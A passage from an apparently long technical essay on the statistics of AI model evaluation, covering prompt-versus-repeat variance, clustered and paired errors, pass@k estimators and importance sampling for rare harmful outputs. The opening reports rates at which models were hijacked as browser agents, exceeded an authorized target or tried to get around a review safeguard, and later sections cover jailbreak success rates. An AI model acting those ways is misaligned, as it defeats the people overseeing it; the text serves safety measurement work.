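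Zeros like this can disappear when the settings change. The previous model, Opus 4.8, also scored zero across 129 browsing environments with safeguards on and reasoning off, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. With reasoning on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. For the earlier Opus 4.6, the article also reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

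*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases. Ten would be enough to show an improvement, since a model with a 48% failure rate would have no failures in ten cases only about once in 700 attempts. But ten cases without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

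Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation covering more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review, while Sol did so 5% of the time. If every task was a fair trial, the upper bound on Astra's rate of attempts would be about 1 in 18,000. But the model had no reason to try in tasks where the safeguard didn't interfere with its work, so the number of real trials was probably smaller.

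## Dividing a budget between more prompts and more repeats

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 answers could run 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. This choice greatly affects how precisely the evaluator can estimate the average rate over the prompt distribution.

The estimate varies for two reasons. Prompts have different rates, so the result depends on which prompts the evaluator happened to draw, and repeats on the same prompt can get different verdicts. Suppose the evaluator draws N prompts independently and runs each K times. For a prompt with rate p(x), the average of the K verdicts has variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/K around that rate. The rates themselves vary between prompts with variance Var(p(x)). The two sources add up, and averaging over N prompts divides the total by N:

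variance of the score = (Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/K) / N

Here E means the average over the prompt distribution. More prompts reduce the error from both kinds of variation, while more repeats reduce only the error from variation between repeats.

With one run per prompt, the expression in the outer brackets always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average rate, so the ordinary binomial standard error applies. Two tests with the same average can divide that total differently between variation across prompts and variation across runs of the same prompt. *New Report*, NIST's 2026 summary of its work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On a task about logical fallacies, the questions were more alike in difficulty,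 and the models answered each one less consistently.

### Miller's example

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a benchmark whose per-prompt rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the average variance between repeats of the same prompt is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Averaging two repeats per prompt lowers the total to 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, a reduction of one third. Four repeats reduce it by half, and six by five ninths. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the 1/12 between prompts remains.

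For a budget of 1,000 answers, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Prompts | Repeats per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 |

Running 100 prompts ten times each is only as precise as running 250 prompts once. If new prompts cost nothing, running each prompt once is the best way to estimate the average rate. The exception is when every prompt has the same rate, because then it makes no difference how the runs are divided between prompts and repeats.

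Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the limit. In Miller's example, suppose each answer is a single token, true or false. With greedy decoding, the model always gets questions with a rate above 50% right and all others wrong. This eliminates the variation between repeats but triples the variance between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce that variance. Greedy decoding can also change the average. If the rates were spread evenly between one third and 1, it would raise the score from 67% to 75%. Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token directly when the evaluator can see it. This gives the same score as averaging unlimited repeats, but it only works for questions the model answers without reasoning first.

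Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the split in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. They ran 16 models five times per problem with each of two prompt templates, and LeetCode's judge marked the programs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would therefore have divided the variance of the median model's score by only 1.34, compared with 3 in Miller's example. This would have narrowed the score's confidence interval by 14%, and the most it could have narrowed for any model was 23%. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and they warn that repeats could help more at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

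### When repeats are the better purchase

An evaluator who wants to know how the rate varies between prompts needs repeats. Of the two policies in the first section, one leaks the password in 4% of runs on every prompt, and the other leaks it in 40% of runs on one prompt in ten. If the evaluator runs 1,000 prompts once each, both policies leak about 40 times, and no analysis of the verdicts can separate them. With 500 prompts run twice each, the first policy should leak on both runs for about one prompt, and the second for about eight.

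Two repeats per prompt are also enough to estimate how the variance splits between prompts and repeats. If p̂ is the observed rate on a prompt over K repeats, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1) over the prompts estimates the variance between repeats. Subtracting 1/K of that average from the variance of the p̂ values gives an estimate of Var(p(x)), the variance between prompts. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, after which the evaluator can calculate whether further repeats would be useful.

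Prompts can also be expensive. Writing a new agent task and checking that its tests work may take a person days, while another run costs only computing time. If a new prompt costs c times as much as an answer, the best number of repeats is

K = √(c × E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / Var(p(x)))

On the LeetCode problems, five runs per problem would be best if a problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as an answer. The formula gives K = 1 when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and Zhou and colleagues say that repetition starts to help there. But K must be a whole number, so two runs beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as an answer. Overestimating the cost of a problem tenfold, and so doing five runs instead of the best number, widens the interval by only 9%.

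Finally, repeats are useful when the benchmark is the whole population of interest. For example, a support bot might only let users choose from 50 preset questions. The evaluator can test all 50, so the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and the variance is E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(NK). NIST calls performance on a fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*.

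Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much a comparison on a fixed set of questions can differ from one on the wider population of questions. Suppose two models always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But another 100 from the same population could easily reverse the order, since each score would vary with a standard deviation of 5. Wang thinks the fixed set is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. For safety tests, the wider population usually matters more because users and attackers will write their own prompts.

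Even with a fixed benchmark, it's better to cover every prompt before repeating any. If the evaluator runs M randomly chosen prompts from a benchmark of N₀, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the variance from choosing prompts is multiplied by 1 − M/N₀, so it reaches zero only when M = N₀. For a 500-prompt benchmark with rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, running every prompt twice estimates the benchmark's average with a standard error of 1.3 points. Running half of the prompts four times each also takes 1,000 runs, but the standard error is 1.8 points.

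### Why pooling the answers goes wrong

In Miller's example of 100 prompts with ten repeats each, the standard error is 3.2 points for the wider population and 1.3 points for those 100 prompts alone. Treating all NK answers as independent and using the binomial formula gives 1.6 points, which is too low for the wider population and too high for the 100 prompts.

Zhou and colleagues found errors of about the same size in real data. Their pooled intervals were typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, so the formula for correlated runs from the section on single prompts predicts a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99, close to the observed 2.05.

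To get the correct standard error for the wider population of prompts, the evaluator averages the K verdicts on each prompt and divides the standard deviation of the N averages by √N. The spread of these averages already includes variation from both prompts and repeats.

Prompts can be related to each other as well. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and safety testers often wrap the same harmful request in many jailbreak templates. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

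SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (score − average score))²)

If the answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller measured this effect for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when their grouping was taken into account. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. Accounting for grouping almost doubled the error on MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into several languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

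### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Much of the variation between prompts cancels when an evaluator compares two models on the same prompts, because prompts that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error from these differences. If each model's rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, the prompt variance of the difference is 1/12, half of what it would be with separate sets of prompts.

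The variation between repeats doesn't cancel, since the two models' random draws are independent. With one run each it contributes 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, or four times the prompt variance. Repeats are therefore much more useful for comparisons than for single scores. With 198 questions, and the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, because he puts the prompt variance of the difference at 1/9, but a correlation of 0.5 makes it 1/12.)

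Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that repeat noise usually exceeds prompt noise in a paired comparison. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. For typical models that get about half of them right, an unpaired comparison with one run per question needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many repeats alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

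This is compatible with the finding that repeats barely improve the estimate of a single model's score. But even with pairing and repeats, a small benchmark may not be enough to distinguish models. Zhou and colleagues used paired comparisons with five runs per problem and still couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard. They had only 99 problems, and at a temperature of 0.3 there was little noise between repeats to average out. More problems would have helped most, as they generally do in paired comparisons if adding a problem takes no more resources than sampling another answer.

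### Estimating every prompt's rate at once

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own beta posterior, as in the earlier example of 3 leaks in 100 runs. It then draws values from all the posteriors to estimate any summary of the prompt set, such as the lowest rate or the number of prompts with rates above some threshold.

In one study, GPT-4o mini received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each worded to make it start with a compliant sentence. Under greedy decoding it refused 98 of them. After 50 sampled answers per prompt, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal rate above 95% was 94, and at least one prompt almost never got a refusal. Ten answers per prompt were too few to establish whether a refusal rate was above 95%. With the study's Beta(½, ½) prior, ten refusals out of ten give only about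 a 69% probability that it is, while 50 out of 50 give about 98%.

In a second experiment, a judge model compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on 80 everyday prompts. The average probability of preferring GPT-4o mini was close to even, between 51% and 53%, but on about 23 prompts the judge preferred GPT-4o mini at least 75% of the time. The 51% to 53% range applies only to the average over those 80 prompts. If the preference rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the margin of error for the wider population of prompts would be about 6 percentage points either way.

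Longjohn and colleagues also tried choosing each prompt based on how much another answer to it was likely to reduce uncertainty about how many prompts were above the threshold. This worked faster than cycling through the prompts in order in the preference test, but it gave no clear advantage in the refusal test, where most of the prompts behaved alike.

Their model treats the prompts as unrelated, and they suggest hierarchical modelling as a next step. A hierarchical model assumes that the per-prompt rates come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the prompts. Suppose a prompt leaks in 3 of 10 runs. With a uniform prior, its estimated rate is 4/12, or 33%. If the distribution estimated from the other prompts is Beta(1, 24), which has a mean of 4% and little spread, the estimate falls to (1 + 3)/(25 + 10), or 11%. If it is Beta(0.067, 1.6), which has the same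 mean but a much wider spread, the estimate falls only to 26%.

This pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, because an unusually high count is often partly due to chance. It can also hide a dangerous prompt if the assumed distribution gives too little probability to extreme rates. An evaluator who finds a prompt with an unusually high count should run it more times so that its data outweigh the prior.

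A full hierarchical Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on the common distribution, so the final interval includes the uncertainty from seeing only N prompts. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute that can represent several nested levels, such as runs within tasks within subject areas. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared such models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On an agent benchmark, when the amount or structure of the data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning changed only a quarter as much as the bootstrap's. A strong prior can also keep an estimate steady, so this stability doesn't show that the estimates were accurate. NIST tested a related technique, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 models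 and got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging gave, but the technique requires more assumptions about the data.

### Wording as a third layer

Each prompt is also just one way of phrasing a request. Changes that preserve the meaning can move a benchmark score by several points, and for harmful requests a rewrite can change the rate by orders of magnitude. If the evaluator tries W wordings of each prompt, chosen separately for each one, and runs each wording K times, the variance becomes

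(variance between prompts + variance between wordings/W + variance between repeats/(WK)) / N

If the aim is an average over wordings and the number of answers per prompt is fixed, it's better to use a new wording for each answer than to repeat the old one. If all the prompts share a template that lowers every score by two points, adding more prompts won't reduce that error, and only trying more templates will average it out.

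In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) estimate how many rewordings a benchmark needs. They run a reference model on 100 random variants of the whole benchmark, varying details such as the instructions, the order of the answer choices and whether letters or numbers label them. They then take many subsets of n variants and compare each subset's average score with the average over all 100. The required number is the smallest n for which 95% of subsets come within one percentage point of that overall average. The variance of the scores must meet the same test.

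If scores have a standard deviation of s points between variants, meeting the requirement for the average takes about (1.96 × s)² variants, which is 4 for s = 1, 16 for s = 2 and 35 for s = 3. But comparing subsets with the pool they came from makes the answer somewhat too low, because a subset containing all 100 variants would match the pool perfectly even if the pool were unrepresentative. For s = 3, the procedure would give about 26 variants instead of 35.

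Lior and colleagues applied the method to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three question-answering benchmarks. The models' score ranges often overlapped so much that the choice of prompt wording could have changed which model ranked first. The number of variants needed depended on the model and the benchmark. The reference runs with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost $420, but an 8-billion-parameter version gave a safe upper estimate of how many variants the larger one needed.

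Some of the spread they measured may come from random sampling and question selection rather than wording. They ran GPT-4o at temperature 1, and one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has only 198 questions. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly were spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeated runs with identical prompts would give scores with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. On another benchmark, SimpleQA, each variant also used a different random selection of questions. An evaluator can separate these effects by keeping the questions fixed and running some of the wordings more than once.

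## Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Even a precise average rate leaves some practical questions open. A programmer who can test ten attempted solutions needs only one of them to work. A shop whose agent gets the same refund request from ten customers needs it to be right all ten times. Two measures cover these cases. If p is the success rate on one task,

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

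pass^k = the average over tasks of pᵏ

The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. The second measures reliability. The first measures what a model can do given k attempts, provided that somebody can recognize a successful run. A user who can't tell which of ten answers is right gains little from a high pass@10.

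In safety tests, pass@k measures how likely an attacker is to get what they want at least once in k attempts. Papers on jailbreaking often call it the attack success rate at k.

The average rate determines neither measure:

| Policy | Average rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.5 on every task | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Rate 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

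The same is true of the two policies that leak the password in 4% of runs on average. If an attacker tries every prompt ten times, the policy that leaks it in 4% of runs on every prompt will leak it at least once on 34% of the prompts. The policy that leaks it in 40% of runs on one prompt in ten will do so on only about 10% of them.

Uneven success rates lower pass@k and raise pass^k, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens out as p rises and pᵏ gets steeper. For an average rate μ, pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, and pass^k is at least μᵏ. People often use the first formula to predict the benefit of retrying, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats it as an upper bound.

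The gap can be large in practice. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, 119 Chinese chess endgames in which a model has to force checkmate against a chess engine. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 12 models, played each position three times and won 22.1% of its games. If it had that rate on every position, pass@3 would be 52.7% and pass^3 would be 1.1%, but the measured values were 38.7% and 5.9%. On the LeetCode problems from the previous section, Zhou and colleagues found that the fifth power of a model's average success rate differed from its rate of succeeding in all five runs by about 34 percentage points.

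### Estimating both measures from the same runs

Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 10 runs and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, but there is a better estimate.

Pick five of the ten runs at random. They are five independent runs, so the probability that they all fail is exactly (1 − p)⁵, whatever p is. An evaluator can therefore count how many of the possible choices contain only failures. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five runs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them use only the seven failures. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. For c successes in n runs, the general formulas are

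estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

When there are fewer than k failures, C(n − c, k) is zero and the first estimate is 1. In the example, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the pass^2 estimate is 0.067, compared with 0.3² = 0.09. The evaluator averages the estimates over all tasks. Chai and colleagues credit the first formula to the 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, and the second to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents.

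The subset estimate of 0.917 is preferable to the plug-in estimate of 0.832, even though 0.832 would be correct if the true rate were 0.3. A policy with a true rate of 0.3 doesn't succeed exactly three times in every ten runs. Averaged over all the counts it could produce, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 is 0.760, which is too low, while the subset estimate averages the correct 0.832. For pass^2, the plug-in estimate averages 0.111 instead of 0.09. Adding tasks doesn't remove the bias, because it has the same direction on every task.

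An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, especially when k is close to n. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, derive the variance for k = n, where the estimate for one task can only be 0 or 1:

variance = (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)²ⁿ

For a task with a 10% success rate, ten runs estimate pass@10 with a standard error of 48 percentage points. Twenty runs reduce this to 29 points and forty to 19. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends two to four times as many runs as k. That is reasonable for a benchmark with many tasks, because much of this noise averages out across them, but it won't give a precise estimate for a single task.

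### When k is larger than the number of runs

If k is larger than n, there are no subsets of k runs to count, and no estimate based on n runs can be unbiased for every p. The expected value of any such estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ have degree k.

Testing more tasks doesn't solve the problem either. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that n runs per task reveal only the first n moments of the distribution of rates, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Many distributions can share those moments.

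A case with two runs per task shows how much this matters. Suppose that, on an enormous benchmark, a model succeeds twice on 12.5% of tasks, once on 25% and never on 62.5%. Each of these distributions of rates would produce exactly those results:

| Rates | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1 on a tenth of the tasks, 1/6 on the rest | 85% | 10% |
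| A beta distribution, Beta(0.5, 1.5) | 66% | 1.6% |

The first two rows are the extremes, so the data show only that pass@10 is between 50% and 85%. With unlimited attempts, the first model would still fail on half the tasks and the second would solve them all.

Bayesian methods give an estimate for any k, but the prior can dominate it. After ten failures in ten runs on one task, a uniform prior gives an expected pass@100 of 90%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 70%. Neither is a sensible forecast for a problem that may be far beyond the model. Chai and colleagues had three runs per position and reported no results beyond k = 3.

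### Why pass@k can follow a power law

Each new attempt at a task multiplies the probability of having failed every time by 1 − p. At a rate of 10%, 22 attempts bring that probability down to about 10%, and another 22 bring it down to 1%. This is exponential decay. Yet two papers from 2024, *Large Language Monkeys* on maths and programming and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on attacks, found that the average over a whole benchmark usually improves much more slowly, following a power law:

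−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is close to 1, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of tasks still unsolved.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ is 1/(k + 1). The unsolved share is then 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999, so cutting it tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. The easy tasks are solved early, and almost all of the remaining failures come from tasks with success rates around 1/k or lower.

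They also prove that, under mild conditions, the benchmark follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ for p near zero. The smaller b is, the more tasks have very low success rates and the less each retry helps. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, and 16 times as many if b is ¼.

A reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues fits this account. It covered attempts at 128 maths problems by Pythia, a family of small open models, and attacks on several well-known models with 159 harmful prompts. On individual problems and prompts, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the distributions of success rates mostly had the predicted tail near zero. The exception was Llama 3 8B. Attacks on it succeeded for every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so its distribution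 had no such tail, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

A benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so it cannot follow the power law forever. Once only the hardest task remains unsolved, the curve falls exponentially, or stays flat if the model can never solve that task.

### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

Developers would like to know pass@10,000 without running every task 10,000 times. A common approach is to calculate pass@k for small k, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line, which assumes a power law. Kazdan and colleagues object that the plotted points all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and that they differ in precision. They add that the power law may not apply yet at small k, or may not hold at all.

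Their alternative is to fit a beta distribution to the success counts on all the tasks, then calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. They also spend more of the budget on the hardest tasks by always running the task with the fewest successes so far. For large k, it hardly matters whether a task's success rate is 25% or 75%, because repeated attempts will solve it either way, but the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% matters a great deal.

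They tested the method on programming problems, maths problems and harmful requests, using records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 tasks. From a small part of these records, they forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000. Their forecasts came closest to the true values across models and datasets. The straight line often predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues underestimated pass@k at large k.

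The comparison with the straight line may be too favourable to the new method. Kazdan and colleagues write the baseline with pass@k itself as a power of k, which can exceed 1, whereas the law in Schaeffer's paper applies to −log(pass@k), so the pass@k it predicts can't exceed 1. Kazdan and colleagues also say that on real data they couldn't easily separate the benefit of concentrating on hard tasks from that of the beta fit. In simulations, concentrating on hard tasks helped most when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones.

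A beta distribution that fits well can also give accurate short extrapolations. Using only two of the five runs per LeetCode problem, Zhou and colleagues predicted the share of problems a model would solve on all five to within 2.3 points on average, though the prediction was easier because the two runs were among the five. But although the beta distribution in the table above fits its data perfectly, its pass@10 forecast of 66% would be off by at least 16 points in either of the other two cases. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast can converge to the wrong value even with unlimited runs if the true rates don't follow a beta distribution. They couldn't check rates below 1 in 10,000, and companies with millions of users need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* recommends publishing such a forecast with the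 full range of values the data allow.

### Has training extended a model's reach?

Researchers also use pass@k to study what reinforcement learning does to a model. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, it has probably made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions, so a model's average success rate on a single attempt can rise while it solves fewer problems in 256 attempts.

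In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found a case where training seemed to expand the set of questions a model could answer at least once. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, then ran both the original and trained models 64 times on each of 100 questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. The original model answered 77 questions correctly at least once, and the trained model answered 81. The trained model answered five questions that the original never got right, and never got right one that the original had answered.

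That is weak evidence of new ability. A question with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of going unanswered in 64 runs, so a model can gain or lose such questions by luck. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. On 100 maths problems not used in training, each model solved three that the other didn't. The comparison with a third model, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions, is more convincing. The reinforcement-learning model answered nine questions that the third model never did, and the reverse happened once. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

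Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. This definition, like other claims about what a model "can" do, means little without a threshold. In practice, they counted a problem as inside the boundary if the model solved it at least once in 64 attempts.

### Ranking models

pass@k is a poor way to rank models by average skill. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian score called Bayes@N instead. For right-or-wrong answers it starts with a uniform prior on each question, as in the beta posteriors described earlier, and averages the posterior means. If a is the plain average over N runs per question, the score is

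(1 + N × a) / (N + 2)

This ranks models in the same order as the plain average. Its advantages over the average are that it comes with a formula for its uncertainty, can use results from earlier models as a prior, and extends to graded answers.

To test how stable the rankings were, Hariri and colleagues ran models 80 times on each problem from four maths competitions. They resampled these runs and recorded how many it took before a ranking of 11 models matched the ranking from all 80 runs and stayed that way. On HMMT 2025, this took 44 runs on average with Bayes@N and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, it took 27 with Bayes@N and 49 with pass@k. On AIME 2025, even the Bayes@N ranking didn't reliably settle within 80 runs. With 20 models, the rankings didn't settle on any of the four competitions.

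However, the reference ranking was itself based on the 80-run average, which favours any method that estimates the average. Hariri and colleagues also ran simulations with known success rates, but they again defined the correct order by average rate. The results show that pass@k is an inefficient way to find the model with the highest average, not that the average can replace pass@k. A model that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the others has a higher average than one with a 50% success rate on every task, but a programmer with ten attempts per task should choose the second model.

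Ranking two models with similar success rates takes many runs under any method. In the simulations, two models had average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. Eighty runs per question ranked them correctly 84% of the time, and about 200 runs per question did so 95% of the time. The ranking applies only to those 30 questions.

With pass^k, having few tasks can be a bigger problem than having few runs. Chai and colleagues drew random subsets of the XiangqiBench positions to simulate a smaller benchmark. With ten positions, pass^3 was zero in 50.6% of subsets for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.5% for GPT-5.5, the second-best model. Gemini had won all three games on only 7 of the 119 positions and GPT-5.5 on only 3, so a small subset often missed them all. A random subset needs 41 positions to have a 95% chance of including at least one of Gemini's seven.

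## Estimating probabilities too small to count

A model can refuse a harmful request nearly every time and still answer it once in several thousand runs. Angell and colleagues looked for such answers using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They took one greedy answer per request from each of five small open models, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but when sampled 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

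| Model | Harmful under greedy decoding | Harmful at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen. The order reversed after 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 Llama was ten percentage points worse.

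A request counts towards the last column whether one of its 10,000 answers was harmful or 5,000 were. Some of the single hits may be false alarms by the judge. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would flag 63% of requests, though false alarms are probably rarer than that, given the low figure for Olmo-3-7B. An evaluator needs a request's rate of harmful answers to tell how dangerous it is, and plain sampling measures low rates badly even in an experiment with more than 15 million answers. For a request with one harmful answer in 10,000, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, a range of more than two hundredfold.

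### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from a different model, in which the behaviour is common, and then correcting for the switch. Let p(y | x) be the probability of answer y under the model being tested and q(y | x) its probability under the sampling model. As before, the judge J returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The rate on prompt x is

p(x) = Σ p(y | x) × J(y) = Σ q(y | x) × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] × J(y)

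The second sum only multiplies and divides by q, so its value is the same, but it is now an average over answers from the sampling model. The evaluator therefore draws n answers from q, gives each a weight of w(y) = p(y | x)/q(y | x), and estimates the rate as

(1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) × J(yᵢ)

If the sampling model produces a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the tested model does, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is unbiased if the sampling model can produce every harmful answer the tested model can. Truncating the sampling model's output could break this condition.

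In the tree of five outputs, the leak B2 has probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Suppose the sampling model picks B with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4, and then picks the leak with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. It leaks in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of runs, and each leak has weight (0.4/0.8) × (0.1/0.5) = 0.1. If 40 of 100 runs leak, the estimate is 40 × 0.1/100 = 0.04, which matches the true probability. The standard error is 12% of the rate, compared with 49% for 100 runs of the original model.

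The gain is much larger for rarer behaviours. Take a behaviour with a rate of 0.0001 and a sampling model that shows it half of the time. In the ideal case, every answer that shows the behaviour has become 5,000 times as common, so each has a weight of 0.0002. The only randomness left is how many of the n draws show the behaviour, and the relative standard error is

√((1 − 0.5)/(0.5 × n))

For 500 draws this is 4.5%. Plain sampling needs about 5 million runs for the same precision, or 10,000 times as many.

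The best sampling model would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal the original model's rate of harmful answers, so a single draw would give that rate exactly. This distribution is generally infeasible to sample from, but it is a useful target when choosing between sampling models.

### Why the measured saving is smaller

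Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain sampling. That factor is so far below 10,000 mainly because real weights are uneven.

Suppose harmful answers come in two styles, blunt and hedged, each with a rate of 0.00005. The sampling model gives a blunt harmful answer 49.95% of the time and a hedged one 0.05% of the time. A blunt answer then has a weight of about 0.0001 and a hedged answer a weight of 0.1, a thousand times larger. Half of the draws are still harmful, but the relative standard error with 500 draws is now about 100%. For the same precision, plain sampling would need only 20 times as many draws, compared with 10,000 times as many before.

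The evaluator may not notice the problem. About 78% of such tests would contain no hedged answers. The estimate would then be about 0.00005, half the true rate, and the standard error calculated from the sample would still be about 4.5%. If one hedged answer appeared, the estimate would rise to about 0.00025.

In general, if a share r of the draws are harmful, and the weights of the harmful draws have a standard deviation of c times their mean, the squared relative standard error is

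((1 + c²)/r − 1)/n

Long answers tend to have uneven weights even without distinct styles, because each weight is a product over all the tokens. Suppose the ratio of the two models' probabilities varies by about 17% from one token to the next, independently. Over 200 tokens, this variation compounds and reduces the saving from an ideal factor of 10,000 to about 15.

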